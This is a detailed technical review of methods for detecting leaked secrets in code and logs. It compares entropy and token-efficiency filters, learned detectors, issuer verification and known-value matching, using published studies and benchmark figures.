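The secrets have more varied characters than other text but less varied tokens, because the tokenizer keeps splitting them into the same short pieces. Chen and colleagues studied why models memorise secrets and didn't test a detector, so any lesson for detection is an inference. Still, the result suggests that a tokenizer splits keys differently from code, as Rice assumed.

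The study also suggests that a scanner shouldn't just calculate entropy over tokens and report high scores, since the secrets score lower than ordinary text on that measure. The figures in the table wouldn't work as thresholds either, because they describe a pool of 102 secrets, and a single secret of 17 tokens can't score above 4.09. The researchers chose secrets that looked like gibberish, so the study can't show how passwords made of words would score.

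### Results on CredData

Rice tested both measures on CredData, a collection of labelled secrets and non-secrets from public code. Rice also tried adding a word filter, which discards strings where words of four or more letters occur more than once.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, threshold 3.5 | 21.1% | 70.4% |
| Token efficiency, cutoff 2.5 | 57.3% | 98.6% |
| Entropy and word filter | 76.6% | 67.1% |
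| Token efficiency and word filter | 80.4% | 95.8% |

On its own, entropy let through about 28,000 false alarms and discarded about 3,000 real secrets. Token efficiency let through 7,894 and discarded 149. The word filter removed most of the false alarms for both, which left them only four points apart in precision, but token efficiency still led by almost 29 points in recall. Entropy's length limit must account for some of that gap, but Rice doesn't break down the results by length.

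The comparison is somewhat biased towards token efficiency, because Rice chose its cutoff of 2.5 after plotting the scores of these same strings, whereas the entropy threshold of 3.5 was the one Gitleaks already used. A lower entropy threshold would have kept more secrets but raised more false alarms.

A more serious limit is that the test covered only filtering, and a scanner has to capture a string before it can filter it. Rice used the positions recorded in CredData to cut each string out of its file, then checked only whether the filter would keep it. The filter correctly keeps `mcjrx4` and `U@kkf8fo!!`, but Gitleaks' generic rule would never have passed them on, because the first is shorter than its ten-character minimum and the second contains `@` and `!`, which it doesn't allow. Rice says plainly that this was a test of a filter, but Help Net Security repeated the 98.6 percent figure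 without saying so.

Rice also ran the full Betterleaks scanner, with a few new and revised rules, on CredData. In these runs the scanner had to find the secrets itself.

| Filter in Betterleaks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 89.1% | 68.7% | 0.776 |
| Token efficiency | 86.3% | 87.6% | 0.870 |
| Token efficiency, with a low entropy threshold on the generic rule | 91.3% | 87.3% | 0.892 |

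Recall with token efficiency is about 11 points lower here than in the filter test, probably in large part because no rule captured the missing secrets. The low entropy threshold removed about 700 false alarms but only 47 real secrets, so entropy is still useful as a second check.

These scores are approximate. Rice revised the rules and tested them on the same collection, though without tailoring them to particular secrets. CredData's own scoring script wouldn't run, so Rice had the AI model Claude write a new one. Rice thinks wrong labels could shift F1 by about 0.05. Token efficiency leads entropy by about twice that, so wrong labels probably don't explain the whole lead.

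### Passwords made of words

Token efficiency misses passwords that resemble ordinary language, which are the ones people can remember. Rice gives `password123` and `chibearsfan123` as examples and adds that it also does badly on passphrases. Entropy catches some of these, including `chibearsfan123`, which scores 3.66 bits, and `Maple-Tuesday-58`, the human password from the earlier examples, which scores 3.63. The passwords it misses are mainly short.

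The filter code that Rice published is stricter still. Before it checks token efficiency, it discards any string that contains a word of five or more letters from its list. If the list includes "maple" or "Tuesday", the filter discards `Maple-Tuesday-58` whatever its token efficiency. The same check could discard real keys in a new format. If Orkney began its keys with `secret_` instead of `ork_` and the list includes "secret", the filter would discard every key, even though the rest of each key would be as random as before. Betterleaks may have changed this code since Rice published it. CodeRabbit, a code-review service, now runs Betterleaks 1.9.0.

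According to *Express YourCELf*, a later post by Rice, most filters on individual Betterleaks rules use both measures and discard a string if its entropy is 3.5 or less *or* it fails the token efficiency test. The entropy condition brings back the length limit, so a rule with this filter can't report any value of eleven characters or fewer. It also misses `kj2h3f2fuaafewa` and most sixteen-digit hexadecimal keys. The recall of 98.6 percent doesn't apply to such a rule.

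The Betterleaks 1.2.0 release notes, *What's New*, include an example filter that discards a string only if its entropy is 2.5 or less and it also fails the token efficiency test. This filter would keep `mcjrx4` and `chibearsfan123`, but also `lookingatcomputer` and many ordinary variable names.

Another option is to check passwords separately, as sekretbarilo does with rules about password strength instead of entropy. But a weak password still grants access, so a detector that looks for strong ones will miss some working credentials.

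### Other languages

A tokenizer's vocabulary reflects the text its developers built it from, and `cl100k_base` suits English best. It splits the Polish word *szczęście* ("luck") into four tokens. The word has nine letters, so its token efficiency is 2.25 and it looks like a secret. Rice's published code happens to avoid this mistake because it counts bytes instead of letters. The letters ę and ś take two bytes each, which raises the score to 2.75, but counting bytes doesn't raise the score of words without accented letters.

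Passwords in non-Latin scripts may have the opposite problem and never reach the filter. The generic rule in Debian's test configuration captures only unaccented Latin letters, digits and a few symbols, so it misses a password written in Cyrillic whether the filter uses entropy or token efficiency.

The cutoff also depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary has more long tokens, so it may split the same string into fewer tokens. Changing a scanner's tokenizer would therefore require a new cutoff.

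### Hashes that look like keys

Rice argues for token efficiency on the grounds that secrets are rare as well as random. Rarity distinguishes a key from a phrase but not from a commit hash, because any particular hash is as rare in ordinary text as any particular key, and both break into short tokens. CredData labels `e2aa9ae57d893a1` as a secret, but the same characters could be the start of a commit hash. The word filter doesn't help either, because hexadecimal strings seldom contain words.

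Other statistics have the same problem. Willison (2026), in *String Redaction Library*, describes a program that checks a string's ratio of vowels to consonants and whether it contains digits. The program flags hashes as well as keys because it too examines only the string. *Secrets That Survive Everything* found that in website code, file names containing hashes, images encoded as text and scrambled library code all have high entropy. It therefore treats a random-looking value as a much stronger candidate if it is beside a name like `apiKey` or `clientSecret`.

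## How learned detectors depend on context

A 32-digit key and a 32-digit hash look alike, but a developer can tell them apart if `MAIL_KEY=` comes before one and `commit=` before the other. Learned detectors are models that pick up such clues from labelled examples, or from the general text that a language model trains on. A developer would guess that the string after `MAIL_KEY=` is a credential even without having heard of the service that issued it. A model that can do the same may catch credentials in formats for which nobody has written a rule.

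A learned detector can catch an unfamiliar credential only if it reads the string, which depends on the detector's design. In a cascade, the model only accepts or rejects candidates that rules have picked. In a tagger, the model reads all the text and marks the credentials itself.

### Rules cap the recall of a cascade

A cascade reports a credential only if the rules pick it and the model then accepts it:

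overall recall = share of credentials the rules pick × share of those the model accepts

Suppose a collection contains 200 credentials. The rules pick 160 of them, along with thousands of harmless strings, and the model accepts 95 percent of the real ones. The cascade finds 152, a recall of 76 percent. A perfect model would raise recall only to 80 percent. Looser rules that picked 180 credentials would raise it to 86 percent with the original model, if the model did equally well on the extra candidates. Because the model can reject false alarms, a cascade can use rules that would be useless on their own, such as one that matches any 32 hexadecimal digits.

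The rules limit which keys the model can detect, and this affects new formats most. If the rules pick 4 of 20 keys from new issuers, the model never receives the other 16, however obvious their context.

Rules can miss a large share of credentials. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public repositories for credentials that still worked. GitHub's push protection, which blocks credentials before they enter a repository, did not recognise the shape of 51.8 percent of those found. A cascade that took its candidates from push protection's patterns could therefore have found at most 48.2 percent. This isn't a general estimate of coverage, because push protection had already kept some recognisable keys out of the sample, which makes its patterns look worse. Truffle Security also counted only credentials that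 it could find and test with the issuer, which leaves out most passwords and makes the patterns look better.

Developers accept the cap because running a large model over everything is expensive. Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, searched the source files of 100,000 scientific preprints for leaked secrets and other sensitive material. The comments in those files contained about 2.4 billion tokens, and processing them all with GPT-5-mini would have cost more than $3,000. Removing boilerplate and repeated comments cut the cost to about $344. But this light filtering is also a first stage, so the model can't find a credential in a comment the filter removed.

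### A cascade tested on SecretBench

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that first finds candidates with the 761 regular expressions behind SecretBench. A language model then classifies each candidate as a secret or not, using a window of 200 characters around it.

The researchers tested the models on 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 harmless strings from SecretBench. They gave some models only the question and others one or more solved examples. They also fine-tuned five smaller models by training them further on 12,000 secrets and 12,000 harmless strings, all labelled. The best of these was LLaMA-3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card.

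| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 82.3% | 86.3% | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 86.2% | 98.1% | 0.918 |
| GPT-4o, several examples | 93.3% | 94.7% | 0.939 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, no examples | 54.1% | 51.3% | 0.413 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, several examples | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0.791 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.985 |

The LLaMA rows seem to average the scores for secrets and for harmless strings. An F1 of 0.413 can't be the harmonic mean of 54.1 and 51.3 percent, since that mean must lie between them. The fine-tuned model found 1,463 of the 1,500 secrets, a recall of 97.5 percent, and raised four false alarms.

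Fine-tuning improved LLaMA from roughly chance level to nearly perfect. GPT-4o found 86 percent of the secrets without fine-tuning. A single example raised that to 98 percent, which suggests that many of its misses came from ambiguity about what the researchers counted as a secret.

Precision would be lower in real use, because half the test strings were secrets, while fewer than one in six SecretBench candidates are. If GPT-4o without examples made errors at the same rates on all of SecretBench, its precision would fall from 82 to about 46 percent. The fine-tuned model's precision would stay above 98 percent, but that estimate is based on only four false alarms.

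The more serious limit is that SecretBench can't show how many credentials the rules miss, because it contains only strings that existing rules had picked. A tool using only regular expressions would flag every string in the test and have a recall of 100 percent. The 97.5 percent therefore measures only the second factor in the formula. If rules picked 75 percent of an organisation's credentials, the whole cascade would find about 73 percent.

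### Copies in the training set

A model can also score well by remembering test secrets that it saw in training. Rahman and colleagues report that identical strings appeared in different pieces of code, but they divided the strings at random and don't mention keeping copies of the same secret together.

More than 70 percent of the secret occurrences in SecretBench must have at least one copy in the same repository. SecretBench has 15,084 occurrences, but only 4,457 if each secret counts once per repository. Even if nearly all of those 4,457 occurred just once, they would make up less than 30 percent of the total. Since 80 percent of the secrets went into the training set, each copy of a test secret had about an 80 percent chance of being there, so more than half of the test secrets probably had a copy in training.

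Some of the test secrets had copies in the training set. It is unclear how much this raised the model's score, because the researchers don't report separate results for secrets without copies. The model wasn't simply recalling a list, though, since it sometimes gave different answers for the same string in different code.

Even with copies removed, this would not be a test of new formats, because a model trained on thousands of Google keys has already learned their format. The researchers didn't train GPT-4o, so copies in the training set don't affect its scores, but they acknowledge that its original training text may have included the public repositories in SecretBench.

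### What the misses reveal

Rahman and colleagues examined the 37 secrets that the fine-tuned model rejected. They disagreed with some of the labels, for instance where SecretBench lists a public key as a secret. In other cases, the model had too little context. Long private keys exceeded its input limit, and doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens reduced the number of misses.

The researchers also praise the model for ignoring this code:

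```
if username == "user123" and password == "password":
    print("Login successful")
```

They say that the values lack the complexity and randomness of actual secrets. But anyone who types them gets the message "Login successful". The code may be only a demonstration, but a model that learns to treat weak passwords as harmless will also miss weak passwords that work, just as a detector with a placeholder list misses `changeme` when it is a real password.

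The study can't show how much the model relied on context rather than on the strings themselves. Widening the window from 200 to 300 characters raised the fine-tuned LLaMA's F1 only from 0.985 to 0.988. The useful clues may lie close to the candidate string, or the format alone may identify most of the secrets, as the header of a private key does. Testing the model without surrounding text would have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

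### How Privacy Filter tags text

OpenAI tested its own detector, Privacy Filter, without surrounding text. This small open model marks personal information and secrets so that another program can redact them. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tagger that needs no rules to pick candidates.

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens.
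2. For each token, the model scores 33 possible labels. One means "nothing private". The other 32 combine eight categories, such as phone number, address or secret, with four positions: the beginning, inside or end of a marked passage, or a passage of a single token.
3. A decoder chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text, allowing only sequences that make sense. An "inside" label can't follow "nothing private", for example. This makes the program less likely to mark scattered fragments of a key.

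An operator can adjust the decoder to mark more text, which raises recall and lowers precision.

The model began as an ordinary language model, which reads from left to right. OpenAI then converted it so that each token could draw on text on both sides. In each of the model's eight layers, a token draws on at most 128 tokens in either direction. Information can travel further by passing from layer to layer, but no more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens. A clue 2,000 tokens before a password therefore can't affect how the model scores the password, even though the model accepts texts of 128,000 tokens.

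De Bourcy and colleagues tested whether a detector could use distant clues by giving it texts that define a code word early and use it later. In one, the writer announces that "marigold" will refer to an electricity account number, and gives the number after "marigold" much later. Recall fell as the gap between definition and use grew. The researchers suggest that the training data had too few such cases, but more training data can't extend the detector's reach beyond 1,024 tokens.

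### High recall on code, low recall on bare secrets

On CredData, the collection of public code that Rice used to test token efficiency, Privacy Filter had a recall of 96.5 percent and a precision of 74.7 percent. These figures are calculated per token, not per credential. A private key can be hundreds of tokens long and a short password only four, so a model that marks every private key but misses most passwords can still have high token recall. When de Bourcy and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if its start and end were exactly right, F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.617. They attribute the drop to secrets that the model marked only in part, which a redactor would leave partly exposed.

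The result is also weak evidence of how well the detector handles new formats. The researchers used a test portion of CredData. They state that they did not train on PII-Masking-300k, another of their test collections, but they don't say the same about CredData, and their training data included material on real and fake secrets in software.

To measure how much the model relies on clues, de Bourcy and colleagues had GPT models write about 3,600 short English examples. In a third of them, a phrase before the value says what it is, as in "This is my home landline number:" followed by the number. In another third, the phrase comes after the value, and in the rest there is only the value. For secrets, the results were:

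| Text around the secret | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 36.1% |
| Clue before | 98.7% | 70.8% |
| Clue after | 100% | 41.6% |

When the context gave no clue, the model missed nearly two-thirds of the secrets. Some of these misses are excusable, because nobody could tell that `Maple-Tuesday-58` on its own is a password. The model still found 96.2 percent of email addresses, which are recognisable by their layout.

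The model's misses in the other two rows are harder to excuse, because the text states plainly what the value is. When the clue came before the value, the model still caught only 70.8 percent of secrets, a lower share than in any other category except addresses. When the clue came after, it caught 41.6 percent, barely more than the 36.1 percent it caught with no clue. If secrets made up an eighth of each set, each figure rests on about 150 examples, so the difference between 36.1 and 41.6 percent could be chance, but 70.8 percent is too far above both for chance to explain.

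De Bourcy and colleagues don't explain why position matters so much for a model that can read in both directions. Perhaps the model had few examples of a value followed by its name, because people usually give the name first. The clue can also come after the value in code, as in `connect("heron42lake", role="db_password")`.

The exact figures are uncertain because the model card gives the overall recall with the clue in front as 86.3 percent in one place and 95.6 percent in another, for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples. The 95.6 percent figure comes from a comparison of twelve languages, in which recall for the other eleven ranged from 71.5 percent for Turkish to 82.1 percent for Korean. The model may therefore make less use of a clue like "password is" in another language, although the comparison covers all categories and doesn't report secrets separately.

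Misleading context can also make a detector miss a value. Another test attached harmless descriptions to private information, for example by putting "This is a dice-roll sequence" before an account number. Recall over 178 such examples was 68.7 percent. It fell to 63.1 percent on a set with unusual spacing, which included an API token broken up by spaces. These tests also mix several categories.

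According to its model card, Privacy Filter may miss novel credential formats, project-specific token patterns, and secrets split across surrounding syntax. The card doesn't report recall for any of these.

### What fine-tuning could repair

OpenAI recommends that organisations fine-tune Privacy Filter if their needs differ from its defaults. In a demonstration on legal and medical questions, training on 1 percent of the available examples raised F1 from 0.545 to 0.879, and training on 10 percent raised it to 0.962. But de Bourcy and colleagues left secrets out of this test because the dataset has no category for them. The gains came partly from teaching the model a different labelling policy, under which only information about the person asking the question counts as private.

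The best evidence that fine-tuning helps models detect secrets is therefore LLaMA's improvement in the study by Rahman and colleagues, where the training and test secrets came from the same collection. An organisation could expect a similar improvement on credentials like those it trains on. If it uses Orkney, for example, it can generate thousands of fake Orkney keys, place them in realistic logs and messages, and train the model to mark them. But Orkney keys have such a regular format that a pattern rule would do the same job with less effort.

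Fine-tuning is more useful where no rule can be written. An organisation could train the model on passwords in sentences like those its staff write, in its own languages, with the clue sometimes before the password and sometimes after it. This might close much of the gap between 41.6 and 70.8 percent, because the text already contains the information and the model only has to learn to use it.

Training can't supply information that the text lacks, such as whether a bare hexadecimal string is a key or a hash. An organisation also can't generate examples of a format it has never heard of. It could train a model on hundreds of invented formats, hoping it learns what issuers' keys have in common, but it would need to test the model on formats kept out of training.

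### GitHub's detection of passwords

GitHub has used language models to find passwords since 2024. GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024) describes a feature that searched only files in repositories, not issues or pull requests, where people discuss code in ordinary prose. The feature also couldn't block a password before it entered a repository. By October 2024, it was on in more than 350,000 repositories, according to GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024).

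False alarms were the main difficulty. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a second model that checks what the first one finds. A program extracts a few facts about how the code uses the value, such as whether a variable holding it is later passed to an authentication header or a database client. The model then judges from those facts whether the value is a real secret. This step removed 75.76 percent of the alerts that customers had already confirmed as false. A model that rejected every alert would have removed 100 percent, so the figure means little without the share of real secrets that GitHub's model also rejected. GitHub says detection performance remained strong but gives no number.

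In October 2026, GitHub replaced the large language model it used to detect secrets with a much smaller one. *Secret protection must scale with software* (Havens, 2026) presented the change as a way to stop more credentials before they enter a repository's history. In the new detector, regular expressions first pick out strings that resemble passwords, tokens and other credentials (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*). A fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a model that classifies text instead of writing it, then scores each string using the file path, the type of credential, variable names and nearby code or text.

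The change cut the cost of running the model by more than 98 percent and the median scan time by 86 percent. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, reports that the model is fast enough to check code while a developer waits for a push to go through, and that GitHub expects it to more than double the number of secrets that push protection can stop. Until now, push protection has blocked about 30 percent of newly detected secrets, and GitHub has found the rest only after they were exposed. *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced that GitHub had put the blocking feature in private preview and automatically moved existing users of password alerts to the new model.

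GitHub guarded against duplicates more carefully than Rahman and colleagues report doing. Before splitting its data into training and test sets, it grouped all rows that shared a repository, a candidate value or an example. Remembering a particular password therefore doesn't raise the model's test scores, though knowing a format still may, since two keys from the same issuer in different repositories can end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

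None of GitHub's published figures measures recall. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub's model for secret detection*, report an 11.5 percent rise in "weighted acceptance", but this covers only alerts that the scanner raised, not secrets it missed. The 30 percent figure is a share of the secrets that GitHub detected, so it also excludes those that the regular expressions failed to pick out.

The model also relies on inputs that come with code, but a password in a chat message has no file path and usually no variable name. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* warns more generally that a model can do well on a clean benchmark but do poorly on real inputs, where important context may be missing or cut short.

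### New to the rules or new to the model

Some of the evidence that models generalise beyond rules comes from experiments that gave them no rules. Dubniczky and colleagues describe SecretLoc, in which Alecci and colleagues had a language model search Android apps for secrets without predefined patterns. It found kinds of key that rule-based scanners had missed, including OpenAI's, which makes the approach useful to operators whose scanners lack rules for those keys.

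Developers discuss OpenAI keys all over the public internet, so the model may well have learned their format in training. Its success with these keys therefore doesn't show that it can recognise a format it has never encountered. The same doubt applies to GPT-4o's results on SecretBench, which consists of public code. A language model has learned more formats, and more recent ones, than most rule libraries contain, and that alone could explain both successes.

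More recent models are much stronger than GPT-4o but still miss secrets. During construction of the benchmark for *Secrets That Survive Everything*, a human analyst found 27 of its 194 credentials after the language model had missed them, so the model found at most 86 percent. That exercise also did not withhold any credential formats from the model. None of the studies here runs a proper test, which would use formats invented after the model's training ended and present each one both with and without contextual clues.

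Evidence that models generalise is consistent with evidence that they rely on clues, because clues let a model handle a new format. The name `MAIL_KEY=` is not specific to Orkney, so a model that has learned to trust such names should catch the Orkney key almost as easily as a GitHub token in the same place, and a tagger could do so without any rule. If the name is removed, the model has only the string. It might still recognise the Orkney key, because many issuers' keys typically have a short prefix, an underscore and a run of random characters, but a bare hexadecimal key or a password lacks that structure.

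A learned detector's recall on new formats will therefore vary with the kind of text it scans. Privacy Filter did best when a name came directly before the value, as it does for most values in source code and configuration files. In other text the name may be missing. For example, the command `cat mail_token.txt` prints only a key, so a detector that scans just the output doesn't have the word "token" as context.

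## Matching known values and checking with the issuer

Even when a command prints only a bare key, Orkney can tell whether it issued the key, and the operator may have a copy on file. A detector can therefore use verification, which sends a candidate to its issuer to see whether it works, or known-value matching, which searches the text for credentials the operator already holds.

### Sending a candidate to its issuer

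1. A rule picks a candidate and identifies the issuer.
2. The scanner sends the issuer a request that uses the candidate to log in. The request should require a login but change nothing. For an Amazon key, TruffleHog calls `GetCallerIdentity`, which only returns the account that the key belongs to.
3. The scanner interprets the response.
4. It marks the candidate as active, inactive or unknown.

Leon explains in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that the third step is harder than it looks. A working key usually gets status code 200, but Zenscrape returns 429 when a customer has made too many requests, which also means the key works. Braintree returns 200 for almost everything, so the scanner has to read the response body. To test a database password, the scanner has to connect to the database.

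Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, measured how many candidates verification removes. They ran TruffleHog on 10 million websites and found about two million candidates for 14 services. The issuers accepted 1,748 of them, or 0.09 percent. Results for five of the services were:

| Service | Candidates | Working keys | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |
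| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |

GitHub makes up most of the total because TruffleHog's rule accepts any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, including session IDs and file fingerprints. Of the candidates for services other than GitHub and Cloudflare, 21 percent worked.

According to Demir and colleagues, the rejected Stripe, OpenAI, AWS and SendGrid candidates were well-formed keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced. Such keys would still count as real secrets in SecretBench, so verification would lower a scanner's measured recall on that benchmark, even though it had correctly shown that the keys no longer grant access.

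### Candidates that nobody can check

Verification, like the model in a cascade, can't find a credential that the first stage missed, but it can make a loose rule usable by filtering out false matches. GitGuardian's *Validity checks* gives the example of its detector for Agora API keys, which reports a key only if Agora accepts it. However, GitGuardian had to know about Agora to build that detector.

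If a scanner has no rule for Orkney, it can't determine which issuer to check an Orkney key with. It could send the key to every issuer it supports, but TruffleHog covers more than 800 types of key, so this would expose a working credential to hundreds of unrelated companies. A new format from a familiar issuer also causes problems. According to Leon, supporting a new key type essentially means maintaining a whole new detector.

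Generic secrets have the same problem. GitGuardian's *Validity check product update* explains that a scanner can't tell from a JWT in source code which service accepts it. GitGuardian reports that 46 percent of the leaked critical secrets it finds have no checker. The company has an interest in a high figure because it sells a product that ranks secrets by other means, but passwords alone would make the share substantial.

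Connection strings are an exception, because they include the address of the database. But following an address found in scanned text carries a risk, because whoever wrote the text can choose where the scanner sends its request. Truffle Security's *Contributor spotlight strengthening TruffleHog SSRF protections* describes several detectors that allowed this. None of the reports about them showed a way to cause harm, but the company fixed them all.

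Sometimes a detector can identify a credential's issuer but can't contact it. GitLab doesn't support verification on systems without internet access. GitGuardian's servers can't reach its customers' internal services, so it offers a program that checks stored secrets from inside the customer's network. Since August 2026, customers have also been able to run their own checks and submit the results (GitGuardian, *Set your own validity status on a secret*, 2026). Verification also isn't possible with only half of a credential, because it can't be used to log in. This may be why TruffleHog ignored lone Amazon key IDs in Mishra's tests.

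### A rejected key may still work

An issuer may reject a working key because the request comes from an internet address the customer hasn't allowed. Mailgun and Brevo, two email services, let customers restrict their keys to certain addresses. GitLab's *Validity checks* warns that a working Mailgun key with this restriction may show as inactive. A restricted Brevo key shows as possibly active, the label GitLab uses when it can't tell whether a key works.

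A key can also work on one server and fail on another. If HashiCorp's cloud service rejects a Terraform token, GitLab still marks it as possibly active, because the token may be for a customer's own Terraform server. GitGuardian customers can choose to check GitLab tokens only against their own server, but GitGuardian warns that tokens that work on gitlab.com will then no longer show as valid.

Permissions can cause the same mistake. If an Orkney key only has permission to send mail, Orkney might refuse a request for account details even though a thief could use the key to send mail.

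These errors matter most when the scanner blocks text. GitGuardian's command-line tool lets a secret through only if a check confirms it is invalid, so it still blocks the secret when the check fails or is impossible. This default is sensible, but it leaves the false alarms in place for every credential the scanner can't check.

### The cost of asking

Verification sends the secret over the network. This is a small risk if the secret goes to its issuer, which already knows it. The risk is larger if two issuers use the same format. For example, DeepSeek and OpenAI keys can both start with `sk-`, so a scanner might send a DeepSeek key to OpenAI.

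Checks also count against quotas and take time. Beamer deducts them from the key owner's monthly allowance, which is 1,000 requests on free plans. According to GitLab's *Secret Detection Validity Checks*, checks with outside issuers typically take less than a minute. That is fast enough for an alert but slow for a redactor that has to finish before the next log line appears.

GitLab checks its own tokens by looking them up in its database, without contacting anyone. An operator can do much the same with any credential it holds, whoever issued it.

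### Searching for credentials on file

In its simplest form, known-value matching is an exact text search. The operator keeps a registry of its credentials, and the detector looks for each one in the text. Suppose the registry contains the Orkney key and the database password from the earlier log line. After redaction, the line reads:

```
09:14:07 deploy commit=3f9a1c07be52d8846a0e97c1f5b24d60837ea9bc MAIL_KEY=[REDACTED] DB_PASSWORD=[REDACTED]
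```

The detector removes `changeme`, which a placeholder filter would have dismissed as a non-secret, and leaves the commit hash in place. It needs no rule for Orkney and does not use the variable names.

GitHub Actions, which runs automated build jobs, masks registered secrets in its logs this way. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that the program running the job does the masking, so the masking covers only secrets that the job used. If a job prints another job's password from a shared file, the password appears unmasked in the log.

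A job can register further values with the `add-mask` command. It has to do so early, because the mask applies only to later log messages (Powell, 2022, *Working with add-mask and GitHub Actions*).

GitHub's *Secure use reference* says that redaction is not guaranteed, because it largely depends on an exact match with the registered secret. It advises against storing a block of JSON as one secret. If the block contains a password and the job prints only the password, the output doesn't match the registered value and may not be redacted. A job should separately register any JWT it creates with a private key, and any Base64 or URL-encoded copy of a secret.

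GitHub also runs pattern rules over the logs to redact some values that nobody has registered. Its *Secrets reference* lists 14 kinds, including JWTs, database connection strings and GitHub's own tokens.

### Chance matches

Suppose an operator holds 1,000 keys like Orkney's, each with twenty random letters and digits, and searches a terabyte of text, or about 10¹² characters. There are 62²⁰, or about 7 × 10³⁵, possible keys. The expected number of chance matches is therefore at most

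1,000 × 10¹² / (7 × 10³⁵) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻²¹

This holds for any text that nobody derived from the keys, including text full of hashes. A match is almost certainly a real copy.

Short values are more likely to match by chance. The secret `mcjrx4` from Rice's examples is one of 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, six-character strings of lower-case letters and digits. A terabyte of random text in those characters would contain it about 460 times.

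Passwords made of words match even more often, because people write the same words for other reasons. `changeme` appears in many setup guides. If someone's password is `test`, masking turns "latest" into "la[REDACTED]". This damages the log and gives away the password, since a reader can guess the missing letters. Matching only whole words would leave "latest" intact but still mask the word "test", and it would bring back the boundary problems of pattern rules.

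GitLab deals with this by not masking short values. The original proposal, *Simple masking of protected variables in logs*, suggested a minimum of about eight characters and excluded values with spaces or multiple lines. *Masked variables*, a git.nrw course page, gives the limits as one line and at least eight characters. These limits exclude `mcjrx4` and multi-line private keys but allow `changeme`, which has eight characters. A better test would be how often a value already occurs in ordinary text, since length is a poor guide to that.

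### Storing hashes instead of passwords

Storing plain passwords in a registry is dangerous, so an operator may store hashes instead. The detector hashes a string from the text and looks for the result in the registry. An ordinary hash protects long random credentials but not passwords, because a thief can hash millions of likely passwords and compare the results. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so the thief needs that key before starting to guess.

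According to HashiCorp's *Audit logging*, Vault, a program for storing secrets, replaces most text values in its audit logs with keyed hashes (HMAC-SHA256), though by default it doesn't hash numbers or request headers. To find out whether a certain password appears in the log, an operator has Vault hash the password and then searches for the hash.

This works because Vault hashes each field separately. Free text has no field boundaries to show where a credential starts or ends. To look for 24-character Orkney keys in a log of a million characters, the detector would have to hash 999,977 overlapping strings, then repeat the process for every other length in the registry.

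That is practical with a fast hash but not with a slow one. HashiCorp's scanner, Vault Radar, combines a secret key with Argon2id, a hash designed to take a lot of memory and computing power. The *Vault Radar FAQ* says this makes guessing very computationally demanding, even for a thief who has both the database and the key. But if each hash took a tenth of a second, hashing those 999,977 strings would take about 28 hours. A detector with a slow hash can realistically check only candidates picked by rules, so it loses the main advantage of exact search, which is needing no rules.

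An operator can also search someone else's collection of leaked secrets without revealing its own. GitGuardian's *Has My Secret Leaked?* describes a service that searches leaks on public GitHub. The operator's computer hashes a secret and sends only the first five characters of the hash, a prefix with about a million possible values. GitGuardian returns encrypted records for all leaked secrets whose hashes start with that prefix, and the computer can decrypt a record only if it has the matching secret.

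### What the registry lacks

Known-value matching misses every credential that isn't in the registry, such as a password an employee keeps in a spreadsheet. An AI agent can also create credentials, for instance by setting up a database user, or find them in a customer's files. A tool that creates a password can register it before showing it to the agent, but nobody can register a customer's key before the agent finds it.

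Matching known values handles changes of form more easily than pattern rules do, because the operator knows the whole value. Base64 can encode the Orkney key in three ways, depending on where the key starts, and each yields 31 or 32 characters that depend only on the key. Searching for those three strings finds the key anywhere in ordinary Base64 text, unless a line break splits the encoded string.

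The detector can also search for fragments. The shortened `ork_7Qm2ZtV9` has only eight random characters, but a terabyte of text has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing them by coincidence. Fragments of passwords would match unrelated text very often.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* describes website settings that developers had encrypted with the CryptoJS library, leaving the decryption key in the same code. The encryption hid the credentials in these settings from every scanner that only read the code, and it would also have hidden them from a search for the original values.

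The registry is also a target. GitHub warns that anyone who can change a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. HashiCorp's sample policy for connecting Vault Radar to Vault lets the scanner read every path in the vault, so an intruder who took over the scanner's account could do the same. Narrower permissions reduce that risk, but the scanner can't match credentials it isn't allowed to read.

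### The methods compared

| Method | Known format, new context | Novel format | No format | Encoded, split or cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Usually, unless a keyword or boundary condition fails | Only through catch-all rules | Only with a telling name or layout | After decoding; rarely if split or cut |
| Entropy and token efficiency | If the scanner captures the string | Often, along with hashes | Many random keys; passwords unreliably | Sometimes, if the result looks random |
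| Learned detectors | Best with a clue just before the value | Plausible with a clue, but untested | With a clue; poorly without one | Little evidence |
| Verification | Confirms candidates that another method found | No, unless someone adds a checker | Rarely; connection strings are an exception | Only after restoring the whole value |
| Known-value matching | Yes, if in the registry | Yes, if in the registry | Yes, if in the registry, but short passwords cause false alarms | Yes, for forms and fragments included in the search |

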